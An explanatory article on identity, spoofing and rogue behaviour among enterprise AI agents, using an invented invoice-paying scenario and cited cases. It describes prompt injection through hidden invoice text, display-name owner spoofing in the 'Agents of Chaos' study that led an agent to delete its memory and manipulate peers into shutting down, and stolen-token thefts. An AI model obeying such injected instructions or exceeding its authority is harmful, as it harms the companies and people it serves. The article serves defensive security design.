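# Identity spoofing and rogue AI agents in companies: one identity per agent, separate authorisation and per-agent kill switches

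## What agent identity, spoofing and rogue behaviour mean in a company

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions with some independence from its operator. It acts through tools, which are ordinary software such as a mailbox, a database or a payment service. When a chatbot drafts a reply to a supplier, a person decides what to do with it. An agent with access to the mailbox can send the reply itself, and one with access to the bank can pay the supplier. Companies now run many such agents, which pass work to one another.

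Any system that receives a request from an agent has to establish "who is acting, on whose authority, and within what limits" (Kalyanasundaram, *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*). Companies have long done this for employees through identity and access management, which covers accounts, passwords, permissions and logs. Agents fit this system badly, so an outsider can pose as one of the company's agents, or a genuine agent can do something nobody wanted it to do.

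### One invoice, four agents

Tarrant Supply is an invented company that sells plumbing parts. A supplier, Kessel Valves, has emailed it an invoice for £18,400. Ruth in accounts asks the company's orchestrating agent, which splits jobs into pieces and assigns them, to pay the invoice if it matches what the company ordered.

Before Ruth could type anything, she had to log in with a password and a security key, and the login service checked both. That check is authentication, which establishes that a party is who or what it claims to be. A credential is whatever the party presents for the check, such as Ruth's password or a program's cryptographic key or certificate. Ruth and the programs are all principals, which are people or software that a system can name, authenticate and hold to permissions.

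When Ruth logs in, the login service issues her a token, a short piece of signed data that contains her name, a list of what she may do and an expiry time. Her browser sends the token with each request, so she doesn't have to retype her password. The usual standard for this is OAuth 2.0, which *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes as a set of specifications for generating, protecting and delivering tokens. The simplest kind is a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it.

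Authentication establishes who Ruth is, and authorisation separately determines what she may do. She might be allowed to pay invoices up to £25,000, read purchase orders and edit supplier records, but not open payroll. When she makes her request, she passes some of this authority to the orchestrating agent, which is called delegation. She needs to pass on only a small part of it, since paying one invoice does not require the power to edit supplier records. Kalyanasundaram holds that delegation may only narrow authority, and that every downstream system should receive the names of both the person who delegated and the agent that is acting.

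The orchestrating agent gives the first piece of work to a reading agent, which opens the invoice, finds the matching purchase order and reports the supplier, the amount and the account number. The mail server authenticates the reading agent and lets it read the invoice folder, but would refuse a request to delete a message. The reading agent also sorts new invoices each night while Ruth is asleep, using its own permissions, which an administrator set in advance. At night, only those permissions should limit the agent, but when it works on Ruth's request, it should also be limited to what Ruth may see.

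A payment-drafting agent then drafts a payment of £18,400 to the Kessel account on file, to be made on Friday with the invoice number as reference. It cannot send the payment. A payment-approving agent compares the draft with the invoice and the order, and signs an approval if they all match. The payment service will not pay without that approval. The drafting agent is therefore the author of the action, and the approving agent is its authoriser. The log records each agent under its own name alongside Ruth's, so an auditor can trace the payment back to her.

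(Six cyber security agencies would advise Tarrant against this arrangement, at least for now. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and human approval on top of agreement among agents when the stakes are high. One of its own scenarios has an agent handling procurement approvals, so the agencies evidently expect some companies to go further.)

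### Why agents strain systems made for employees and fixed programs

Tarrant's old payment program did the same few things at the end of every month, so an administrator could read its code, list the systems it touched, and permit only those. Security engineers call this least privilege. Nobody can confidently write such a list for the reading agent, because it chooses what to do while it runs. If the purchase order is missing, it may search the shared drive, query the warehouse database or email Kessel. Booth and colleagues asked the public how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. Narrow permissions leave the agent stuck on legitimate work, while broad ones invite the behaviour described in NIST's *Back to the Future*, a later post on the same project. The post describes agents that try several routes to a goal, try to use unexpected data or tools,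 and sometimes find forgotten credentials that extend their access.

Employee systems also assume that a person is present to consent to anything sensitive. Tarrant could have its agents ask Ruth at every step, but she wouldn't necessarily consider each request carefully, because agents that ask too often teach people to approve by reflex. NIST compares this to attackers flooding a user's phone with login prompts until the user taps yes.

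Then there is the matter of counting. An employee is one person with one account, while agents can start sub-agents, and operators do not always see them do it. Suppose 300 invoices arrive at the end of the quarter and the orchestrating agent starts forty copies of the reading agent. Each running copy is an agent instance. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, separate four things that people loosely call an agent's identity:

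- the model, meaning the trained weights, which all four of Tarrant's agents may share;
- the agent proper, meaning the instructions and tool access that make one deployment a reader and another a drafter;
- the workload, meaning one particular running copy on one particular machine;
- the delegated identity, meaning the authority that came from Ruth for this invoice.

A check at one of these levels can miss differences at another. Confirming which model is running does not show whether an agent is the drafter or the approver, and confirming the configuration does not show whether it is copy 17 or copy 18 of the reader.

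Many companies do not give agents their own identities. Otsuka and colleagues cite survey figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys (fixed secret strings that a program sends to a service to gain access). Others let agents use a human login. If Tarrant's orchestrating agent ran inside Ruth's session, the log would attribute all of its actions to Ruth. The agent would also hold all of her permissions, including the one to edit supplier records, and no administrator could give it fewer.

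A shared service account, which is an account for a program instead of a person, at least avoids using Ruth's name. But as Kalyanasundaram points out, such accounts have no designated owner, no expiry and no link to anyone responsible. With all four agents on one account, the log would show "finance-bot" reading, drafting and approving, and the drafter and approver would be separate in the design but not in practice.

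People disagree about whether companies can extend their existing identity standards to cover agents. Kalyanasundaram argues that they can, and NIST takes a similar position. Otsuka and colleagues argue that identity for agents needs designing from first principles, partly because verifying an agent's identity does not guarantee how it will behave. Inside a single company, the case for extending existing standards looks stronger. In their survey of standards, Otsuka and colleagues themselves rate SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running programs, as ready for production, and they find the worst gaps in long chains of delegation. They are right that a credential cannot guarantee behaviour, but companies already accept that limit in employee badges, so it is not enough reason to redesign identity for agents.

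Official guidance has not settled the matter. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the NIST concept paper received more than 600 formal responses. NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the work as soliciting comments.

### Spoofed agents and rogue agents

Spoofing means getting a system or an agent to accept a false claim about who is speaking or acting. Suppose a thief copies the approving agent's key out of a configuration file and, from a rented server, signs an approval for a forged draft that pays £18,400 into the thief's account. The payment service receives a valid signature and pays, although Tarrant's real approving agent had no part in it. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes this route, through keys that organisations never change, share among agents or protect poorly. It adds that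 detection tools tuned to normal behaviour tend to miss an intruder who works under a trusted identity.

A rogue agent is one that acts outside its intended authority, whether hijacked, misconfigured or misaligned. Here the approving agent runs on Tarrant's own server and signs with its own key. Perhaps the Kessel invoice contained a line of white text telling any software that read it to treat a new account number as verified, and the agent complied. Perhaps an administrator typed the approval limit as £250,000. Or perhaps the agent's goal was to clear the queue by Friday, and it approved everything because that was fast. In each case the agent correctly passes every identity check, because it is the agent it claims to be. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* makes the related point that a system can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a person would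 be unlikely to approve. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted a small real case in which a gym-booking assistant removed another customer from a waiting list while doing its user's task.

The payment log may look the same whether someone stole the approving agent's key or the agent itself went rogue. In both cases it shows the agent's key, a valid signature and the wrong payee. If Tarrant replaces a stolen key, the thief is locked out and the agent can go back to work the same afternoon, but replacing a rogue agent's key gives a misbehaving program a new, valid credential. So an investigator needs to find out early whether the signature came from Tarrant's own server.

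Spoofing can lead to rogue behaviour. A forged message that appears to come from the orchestrating agent can make an uncompromised reading agent do something harmful, and the Australian Signals Directorate guidance lists spoofing and credential theft among the ways that agents go rogue. Its procurement scenario is harder to classify. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the procurement agent's workflow, then uses the agent's broad permissions to modify contracts and approve payments, while the logs look legitimate. Security engineers call this a confused deputy: a party with a lot of authority is made to act for a party with little. It can look like impersonation because the attacker acts under the agent's name. But the real agent made the calls with its own credential, so it was hijacked, and protecting the credential better would not have helped.

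### Where these faults sit in the OWASP list

Many security teams use terms for such risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an online community led by a nonprofit foundation. OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 people. The entries are coded ASI01 to ASI10, and three directly concern identity and rogue behaviour.

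ASI03, identity and privilege abuse, covers attacks that exploit delegated trust, inherited credentials or chains of roles to gain access. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* describes one pattern in which a high-privilege manager agent hands its full access to a worker agent with a narrow task. At Tarrant, this would happen if the orchestrating agent passed Ruth's entire token to a reading agent that needed only one mail folder.

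ASI07, insecure inter-agent communication, covers messages that an attacker can forge, intercept or alter because the agents authenticate each other weakly or not at all. For example, an attacker posing as the reading agent might tell the drafting agent that Kessel has changed banks. Snyk, a security company, distinguishes these attacks on live messages from attacks on an agent's stored memory, which OWASP lists separately.

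ASI10 covers rogue agents, which drift or fall under someone else's control and then cause harm beyond their intended scope. According to PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, the entry concerns how the agent behaves after it diverges, whatever the cause. The white text on the Kessel invoice would therefore fall under ASI01, agent goal hijack, and the bad approvals that followed would fall under ASI10. Snyk's *Rogue agents* adds that each action may look reasonable by itself. A check that examines payments one at a time would let through thirty payments to a new supplier if each was below the limit.

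The remaining entries are tool misuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, cascading failures, and the exploitation of people's trust in agents. Spoofing has no entry of its own. A stolen credential falls under ASI03, a forged message under ASI07, and a counterfeit third-party agent most naturally under ASI04, the supply chain entry.

In the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario attach a named incident to six of the ten entries, including rogue agents. They name none for identity abuse or inter-agent communication, although they refer to leaked credentials in general terms. This is weak evidence of how often spoofing happens, since theft under a trusted identity leaves ordinary-looking logs. But it suggests that the early case for identity controls on agents relied heavily on long experience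 with stolen credentials elsewhere.

### What the three controls are for

One identity per agent means that each agent has its own name and credentials, which are hard to copy. The payment service can then tell the drafter from the approver, and the log records which of them acted. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance calls for developers to build each agent as a "distinct principal", and several technical schemes use the same idea, though no standard is called "one agent, one identity". The control works mainly against spoofing. It makes a rogue agent easier to trace but does not make it behave better.

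Separate authorisation means that the agent that drafts an action cannot also carry it out. A hijacked agent can still draft a bad payment, but no money moves unless the approver also fails.

A per-agent kill switch stops one named agent from acting while the others continue. Tarrant could stop a rogue reading agent on the morning of a large payment run and still make the payments that are already drafted and checked. The reading agent needs its own credential that Tarrant can withdraw, because withdrawing a key shared by all four agents would stop all of them.

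## How agents and their owners are impersonated

An attacker who wants Tarrant's money can pose as Ruth, whose instructions the agents follow, or as one of the agents, whose messages the other agents rely on. An attacker who has copied an agent's token doesn't need to persuade anyone, because the payment service accepts the token from whoever sends it. A check that stops one of these attacks often doesn't stop the others.

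### A false owner

An agent must be able to tell which instructions come from the person entitled to give them. If it relies on the name on a message, an attacker only has to forge that name to impersonate the owner. The agent should also check that the message came from the owner's account.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a small group of live agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes as a full runtime with persistent memory and connections to chat services. Each agent had its own virtual machine, with email, an account on the chat service Discord, and a shell (a command line for running programs). It could also rewrite the files that held its memory and operating instructions.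 Each agent had an owner who administered it, and most of the researchers approached it as outsiders.

In the eighth case, an outsider kept asking an agent named Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The outsider then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash refused again because Discord gives each account a permanent user ID, which had not changed with the name.

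The outsider next opened a new private channel with Ash under the same false name. There, Ash had no access to the earlier conversation or to its own suspicions, and it inferred from the name and the tone that it was talking to its owner. It accepted orders to shut down, to delete the files containing its memory and tool settings, and to reassign administrative access. (The first of these was a forged stop order, which is a problem for anyone designing a kill switch.)

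Ash had compared user IDs correctly once, but nothing made it do so in every channel. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, but note that this only helps on Discord. It would be safer not to rely on the model for this comparison. OpenClaw's gateway is ordinary software that routes messages to the agent, and Wang and colleagues list authentication and access control among its functions. A gateway could refuse administrative commands from every account except Chris's, whatever name the sender displayed.

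After the two weeks, another researcher used the same trick to tell Ash that a named person was threatening Chris, and asked it to warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed its whole contact list and people outside it. The emails really did come from Ash, so checking the sender would not have helped the recipients.

The agents carried out most requests that did not look overtly harmful, even from people who never claimed to be the owner. One such person obtained a list of 124 emails by inventing a deadline and asking for a file in a particular format.

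Other attempts failed. A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, from his own address, claiming to be their owner Andy and saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts. Neither agent believed him, but they checked the story by asking the Discord account that had supposedly been taken over. Andy did control that account, so the answer was right, but an impostor would have given the same answer. The agents also rejected every other proof the researcher offered, so an owner who really had lost the account would have had no way to regain access to them. In another test, an agent refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even after several assurances that it was a harmless exercise.

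These cases don't show how often impersonation succeeds. Shapira and colleagues set out to establish that such failures exist, for which one success is enough. Several researchers failed to spoof the owner before one found the private channel, and the team did not document every failed attempt. The agents are also hard to compare. Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and faced a different attack, so the difference in their results could come from the model, the attack or luck. The cases do show that an agent can refuse a trick in one channel and fall for it in another, so a company learns fairly little from seeing its agent refuse in a single test.

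ServiceNow's platform, which large companies use to automate IT and office work, had a similar weakness. The platform includes AI agents that can change records. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni reported that an outsider could talk to these agents as any user. The platform accepted messages from outside programs, such as chat integrations, if the program presented a secret and the platform could match the sender to an employee's account. However, the secret was the same in every customer's installation, and the match required only an email address. The platform didn't check that the owner of the address had logged in, so an outsider bypassed the company's usual password and second-factor checks.

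Costello demonstrated the flaw by posing as an administrator and having an agent create a new account with full administrative rights. The agent asked for confirmation before acting, but it asked Costello, whom it took for the administrator. A confirmation step adds little protection if an impersonator can answer it.

ServiceNow fixed the flaw within a week by replacing the secret and removing the agent. According to TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*, nobody had seen attackers exploit it when the news came out. AppOmni calls it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, though it also sells protection for such agents. The impersonation was an old kind of mistake, but it became serious because the account now came with an agent that could create administrators on request.

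### A false peer

The attacker sends the forged message about Kessel's new bank under the reading agent's name, and the drafting agent accepts it as genuine. Anyone able to post in the channel could have typed that name, and the system doesn't require the sender to prove that it holds a key registered to the reading agent.

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false claims about an agent's identity from false claims about its state, the paper's term for its current workload, context and abilities. An attacker can fake an identity by inventing an agent that claims a legitimate name, or by reusing a valid credential in a setting it was never meant for. An agent that gives its real name can still misreport its state.

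Agents that use the Agent2Agent protocol, a common format for messages between agents, describe their abilities in a file called an Agent Card. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis by the security firm Trustwave in which a malicious agent abused its card to attract most of the available tasks, without breaking any identity check. At Tarrant, an outside agent might describe itself as the best available reader of valve invoices, and the orchestrating agent would send it the invoices. Checking the agent's key would confirm which agent made the claim, but the orchestrating agent would still need independent evidence that the claim was true.

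Agents can get confused about their peers even when no attacker is present. One agent in *Agents of Chaos* read its own earlier messages in a shared Discord channel, thought a second copy of itself had written them, and began posting its source code so that the two could compare. But an agent in the same study refused to publish a fake "system broadcast" containing hidden instructions for other agents. It also rejected made-up administrator commands in more than fourteen variations, remarking that "fake authority tags don't grant authority". The broadcast test covered only whether the agent would pass the message on, not whether the agents that read it would have obeyed.

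A false agent can also deceive a person. Microsoft's identity service, Entra, lets outside developers offer blueprints, which are templates for agents. A customer who consents to a blueprint gets agents with their own identities. Proofpoint's *BluePhishing* (2026) describes how an attacker could trick someone into consenting to a malicious blueprint. According to eSecurity Planet's *BluePhishing* (2026), researchers demonstrated that this consent creates identities in the victim's cloud. Entra would authenticate those identities correctly because it issued them, so the company has to check earlier, when it decides whose blueprints to accept.

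### A stolen token

A thief who uses a stolen bearer token presents a genuine token and deceives the service only about who is sending it. This works because the service doesn't check whether the caller is the party the token was issued to. It can do so by making the caller prove that it holds a private key.

The best documented case involves Drift, a sales chatbot from Salesloft that CyberScoop describes as an AI chat agent. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep records of customers and deals, and Drift held OAuth tokens that gave it access. Attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data between 8 and 18 August 2025, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a report from Google's threat intelligence group (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700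 potentially affected organisations.

The attackers presented valid tokens and ran ordinary database queries, so they did not have to fool a language model or find a security flaw in Salesforce. They then searched the exported records for more credentials, including passwords and access keys for Amazon's cloud, which people had evidently pasted into support tickets and similar records. A single stolen token could therefore lead to systems that Drift had never connected to.

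On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every Drift token, which cut off the real Drift along with the attackers. That revocation, though broad, did not cover everything. Eight days later, investigators confirmed that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts. Google then advised customers to treat every token Drift held as potentially stolen.

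Victims also had trouble telling the thieves from the chatbot because both appeared in the logs as Drift. Larsen and colleagues advised them to look for unusual activity by the Drift user, and to search for particular network addresses and the names of the programs making the requests. Those clues worked because the attackers had connected from unfamiliar places. If they had gone through Drift's own servers, the addresses would have been much less useful.

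Context AI's *Security Update* (2026) concerns a later theft involving a workspace in which users could let AI agents act in their other applications. The company found an intruder in its cloud systems in March 2026 and said in April that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. One of these tokens was apparently used to get into the Google Workspace of Vercel, a web hosting company.

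Vercel was not a customer of Context AI, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, and Vercel's settings did not block this. Context AI stresses that this was a consumer product, separate from what it sells to enterprises. The token still gave access to a company's data. Vercel (2026) did not declare the incident closed until 16 October.

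Attackers now use their own agents to find such credentials. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes groups that used an agentic attack framework to search the code-sharing site GitHub for secrets that applications use to identify themselves. Their agents then logged in as those applications and continued operating inside the victims' systems. A developer who accidentally publishes a secret and waits even a few days to replace it may well be too late.

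Stolen agent tokens are also harder to notice than stolen employee tokens. Valenzuela points out in *The Agent Identity Problem* that people keep schedules and fixed programs make a small, regular set of calls, so deviations stand out. An agent runs at all hours and varies what it does. Tarrant's reading agent might legitimately query the warehouse database at 3 a.m., so the same query from someone with a copy of its token might not stand out.

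### A shared account

A log can misidentify who acted even when nobody intends to impersonate anyone. When an agent runs inside an employee's session, for example, the log attributes the agent's actions to the employee, which misleads anyone who reads it later. This happens when the system doesn't require every request to carry the agent's name as well as the employee's.

*Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) gives the example of a web page tricking an agent into exporting a customer list. The company's monitoring shows an authorised employee running a permitted export at two in the morning. The argument is based on how tokens work. Documented incidents of this kind are hard to find, as expected when the logs look ordinary.

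Giving each agent its own name doesn't prevent impersonation if one credential can log in as all of them. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) examines the blueprints that the BluePhishing attack exploits. Anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint can log in as any agent made from it, including agents at other companies. Datadog demonstrated this by taking over a privileged agent through a third party's blueprint. In one respect this is worse than an openly shared account, because an auditor who sees the approving agent's own name has no particular reason to doubt it, but would know that "finance-bot" could be any of four agents.

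### The confused deputy

In every case so far, somebody was wrong about who was acting, but a confused deputy can do just as much damage when everyone knows who is acting. Norm Hardy named the problem in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells the story of a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file for its debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed it and the billing records were lost.

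The operating system had correctly identified the compiler and looked up its permissions. But the compiler was acting with two sets of authority, its own and the user's, and the request to open the file did not specify which applied. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference to a file that carries the permission to use it. A user would then have to pass the compiler the permission together with the file's name, and this user had no permission for the billing file.

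An agent can be misled through any text it reads, so it is more exposed than the compiler, which could be misled only through a file name. In the tenth case in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher who did not own Ash proposed that they write a "constitution" of rules for running the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher could still edit it. The researcher later added "holidays" on which agents were supposed to behave in special ways, including a security test day that called for getting other agents to shut down. When the researcher told Ash to check what day it was, Ash emailed another agent, Flux, and tried to manipulate it into shutting down.

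The researcher also added a table of banned members, and Ash used permissions the researcher lacked to remove people from the server, including members of the research team. Ash also passed the link to another agent, Jarvis, without being told to, so the researcher could now reach Jarvis by editing the same page.

Better authentication would not have helped here, because it establishes only who sent a request, and nobody was misidentified. Discord correctly identified Ash when Ash removed the members. If Flux had verified the email's sender cryptographically, it would have correctly found that Ash sent it. Ash also knew who its co-author was. Preventing the removals would have required checking whose wishes Ash was carrying out and whether that person was allowed to remove members.

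Shapira and colleagues attribute both this attack and the display-name attack to the way language models work. A model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them, and they expect this weakness to persist even with an authentication layer. That seems right for the constitution attack but too pessimistic for the display-name attack, where a gateway could have compared two user IDs before the model read the message. There is no similar comparison for detecting one bad paragraph in a document that an agent has good reason to read.

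Valenzuela describes a contract with a hidden instruction, like the white text on the Kessel invoice, for the agent summarising it to send the credentials it can see to an outside address. Because the agent's identity is valid, he argues that a system should check the action itself. It can compare "send credentials to this address" with a list of what a contract-reading agent is meant to do, and refuse the action regardless of what the agent has been told.

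## How each agent is given its own identity

A company can keep an attacker from posing as the reading agent by registering each agent under its own name and giving the running program a credential that matches that name. Tools and other agents then check the credential before acting on anything the agent sends.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include "traceable identity" among ten principles for managing agents, in a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities. Under this principle, every agent has a unique identifier that others can verify. Its credentials expire and cover only listed permissions, and the agent cannot transfer them. This helps keep impostors out, lets investigators trace an action to the agent that took it, and lets operators step in when an agent malfunctions.

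### From registration to retirement

Tarrant's payment-approving agent needs an identity before it can sign anything. Owen, who runs Tarrant's finance systems, registers it under a unique name and records its purpose, the model it uses and who is accountable for its behaviour. Kalyanasundaram treats the unique identity and the accountable owner as the two requirements a company cannot waive. He suggests keeping these records with SCIM, an existing standard for managing accounts across many systems, which allows extra fields such as the owner and the model version. If Owen resigns, an administrator can list every agent he owned and assign each one a new owner.

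Booth and colleagues asked the public which details an agent's identity needs, and whether they should stay fixed or change with each task. It seems sensible to give each agent a permanent name and to put task-specific details, such as the user it is working for, in a token that expires soon after the task.

When the approving agent starts up, an issuing service checks what is running before giving the agent a credential. This check, called attestation, is part of a wider "posture assessment" described in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The evidence may be a signed statement from the machine's security hardware, a fingerprint of the software, or a record from the system that launched the program. One such signal may be enough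 for a low-risk agent, while a riskier agent may need several independent signals.

At Tarrant, the issuing service might compare the program's fingerprint with that of the version Owen approved. An attacker who starts a different program and calls it "payment-approver" would get no identity. The check covers only the software, not what the model does after reading the white text on the Kessel invoice.

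If the evidence is good, the issuing service gives the agent a credential that might last an hour. Kasselman and colleagues require that the language model never has access to the credential. The ordinary software around the model holds it and uses it when the model calls a tool. A hidden instruction to send all credentials to an outside address would fail because the model would have none to send.

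They also reject fixed API keys for agents, because such keys don't identify anyone, tend to last a long time and are hard to replace. Kalyanasundaram, however, would accept a simple shared secret for a low-risk agent in a controlled environment. The stricter rule looks better for Tarrant, because the drafting agent relies on the reading agent's reports. Anyone who can pose as the reading agent can therefore influence a payment, even though that agent seems low-risk because it only reads.

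The agent requests a new credential shortly before the old one expires, and the issuing service repeats its checks. If somebody has altered the program since the last check, the renewal can fail until Owen approves the new version. Bengio and colleagues want model developers to announce significant changes, such as further training, so that their customers know when to check again. Automatic renewal prevents outages caused by forgotten expiry dates. However, it makes every agent depend on the issuing service, and an outage there that outlasts the credentials would stop all of them.

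When a company retires an agent, it withdraws the agent's credentials and any identities and permissions the agent passed to sub-agents. Otherwise, Kalyanasundaram warns, the company accumulates identities that nobody owns. Carleton, an engineer at Anthropic, adds in the draft *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026) that a platform should never give a retired agent's identifier to another agent. If Tarrant reused the name "payment-approver", the new agent could inherit permissions that somebody forgot to remove, and an auditor could mistake its actions for the old agent's.

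Some agents exist for only a few minutes, like the forty copies of the reading agent that run at the end of the quarter. Owen could not register each copy by hand, but he can register the reading agent once and let the issuing service attest each copy and give it its own short-lived credential. Telling the copies apart afterwards takes further work.

### What a SPIFFE certificate contains and how a service checks it

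SPIFFE is the most mature way to do this for running programs. Its identifiers have two parts. The first is a trust domain, which is the area covered by one issuing authority, and the second is a path that names the program. The path can follow whatever scheme the company likes. Teleport's *Introduction to SPIFFE* uses one made up of a region and a service name. Tarrant's approving agent might be:

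`spiffe://tarrant.example/finance/payment-approver`

Anyone can type this identifier, so the agent also needs a document that proves the identifier belongs to it. SPIFFE allows two kinds, a signed token and a certificate in the X.509 format that websites use. The certificate for the approving agent would contain:

- the identifier above, in a field called the Subject Alternative Name;
- the agent's public key, which matches a private key that only the agent should hold;
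- the time at which the certificate expires;
- a statement that the agent may use the key to sign, but not to issue certificates to others;
- the signature of Tarrant's issuing authority.

SPIFFE's *X509-SVID* standard requires exactly one SPIFFE identifier in each certificate, because several would complicate auditing and access decisions. If one certificate contained both "payment-drafter" and "payment-approver", the payment service could not tell which role the caller was acting in.

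When the approving agent connects to the payment service, each side presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. This is called mutual TLS. The payment service then makes several checks:

1. The signature leads back to the authority for the trust domain in the identifier. Envoy's *SPIFFE Certificate Validator (proto)*, the documentation for a widely used network proxy, explains why the domain matters. Suppose Tarrant also accepts certificates from Kessel's authority for Kessel's own agents. If that authority signed a certificate with a Tarrant identifier, the proxy would compare it with Tarrant's authority and reject it.
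2. The certificate has not expired.
3. It contains exactly one identifier, and the identifier has a path after the trust domain.
4. It is a certificate for a caller, not one that an authority uses to sign other certificates.
5. The identifier matches one that the service has on its list.

A careless entry on that list can undo the other four checks. The Janssen Project's login software, which accepts SPIFFE certificates, allows wildcards when it compares the presented identifier with the registered one. If an administrator used a wildcard to register everything under `finance/` as a single client, the drafting agent and the approving agent would both pass as that client. Tarrant would in effect have one "finance-bot" account again, even though every agent had its own certificate.

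Mutual TLS also has trouble with proxies, which many companies put between their programs and their services. The encrypted connection often ends at the proxy, so the payment service receives the proxy's certificate instead of the agent's. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the agent also sign each request, because the signature remains intact when the proxy passes the request on.

### Naming the user as well as the agent

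The certificate identifies the approving agent but contains nothing about Ruth. A token can name both.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines a way for a program to trade one token for another. The program sends the login service a subject token, which represents the user, and an actor token, which represents the program. It can also specify the service where it wants to use the new token and the permissions it needs. The login service checks both tokens and decides whether the program may act for the user. The user's token may include an entry called `may_act`, which names a permitted actor and which the login service can use in making that decision.

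Ruth's request reaches the drafting agent through the orchestrating agent, so two exchanges take place. The orchestrating agent first trades Ruth's token for one that names it as her actor. It passes the new token to the drafting agent, which trades it for one that the payment service will accept:

```
{
  "iss": "login.tarrant.example",
  "aud": "payments.tarrant.example",
  "exp": 1796205900,
  "sub": "ruth@tarrant.example",
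  "scope": "draft_payment",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://tarrant.example/finance/payment-drafter",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://tarrant.example/finance/orchestrator"
    }
  }
}
```

- `iss` is the login service that issued and signed the token.
- `aud` is the service that should accept it.
- `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, which here means 10:05 on 2 December 2026.
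- The first `sub` is Ruth, whose authority the agent is using.
- `scope` is the permitted action. Ruth may edit supplier records, but nobody can use this token to do so.
- The outer `act` names the drafting agent, which is acting now.
- The inner `act` names the orchestrating agent, which acted before it.

The payment service can now log "payment-drafter, for Ruth, drafted a payment of £18,400". With a borrowed login, the entry would name only Ruth. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, and their exchange can produce tokens that allow it. If the program sends the user's token without its own, the login service can't name the agent. Tarrant therefore has to require the actor token, because the standard doesn't guarantee that the agent's name will appear.

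When the reading agent sorts invoices at night using its own permissions, it gets a token that names only the agent. An auditor can then separate what the agent did for Ruth from what it did on its own behalf. Kasselman and colleagues also propose that each log entry record the tool, the requested action, whether the service allowed it, the time, and a reference number that links related entries. An auditor could then trace the Kessel payment from Ruth's request to the bank. The entries would still not prove that Ruth wanted this particular payment, because the token shows only that the login service let the agent act for her.

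The standard supports longer chains less well. Jones and colleagues tell services to base access decisions on the user and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. So Tarrant could not use the inner `act` to enforce a rule that the drafting agent may draft payments only when the orchestrating agent has sent the work. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for preserving or validating a chain across several exchanges, and proposes some.

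Even the field that holds the agent's name varies. Kasselman and colleagues use a different one, `client_id`, and put the user in `sub`. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent format because the existing specifications do not provide one. Until the industry agrees on a format, a company that buys services from several vendors should check that they all log the agent and the user in a way its auditors can match up.

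### Whether agents need a new kind of identity

Some engineers think agents need no special treatment. Kasselman and colleagues define an agent as a workload (a running program) that repeatedly consults a language model and calls tools until it reaches a stopping point. Companies have been issuing identities to workloads for years. In these engineers' view, a new class of identity would duplicate existing work and probably produce systems that cannot recognise each other's agents.

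Kalyanasundaram agrees that workload identity is a good foundation, but argues that by itself it is better at identifying a service than at showing on whose behalf the service acts and with what consent. In *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, a Huawei draft, Ni and Liu (2026) also seek independent identities for agents, but within the IETF's existing work on workloads. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that SPIFFE identifies the running infrastructure, not the model. If a supplier swapped the model behind Tarrant's approving agent but left the surrounding program unchanged, the agent could keep its certificate and start making different decisions.

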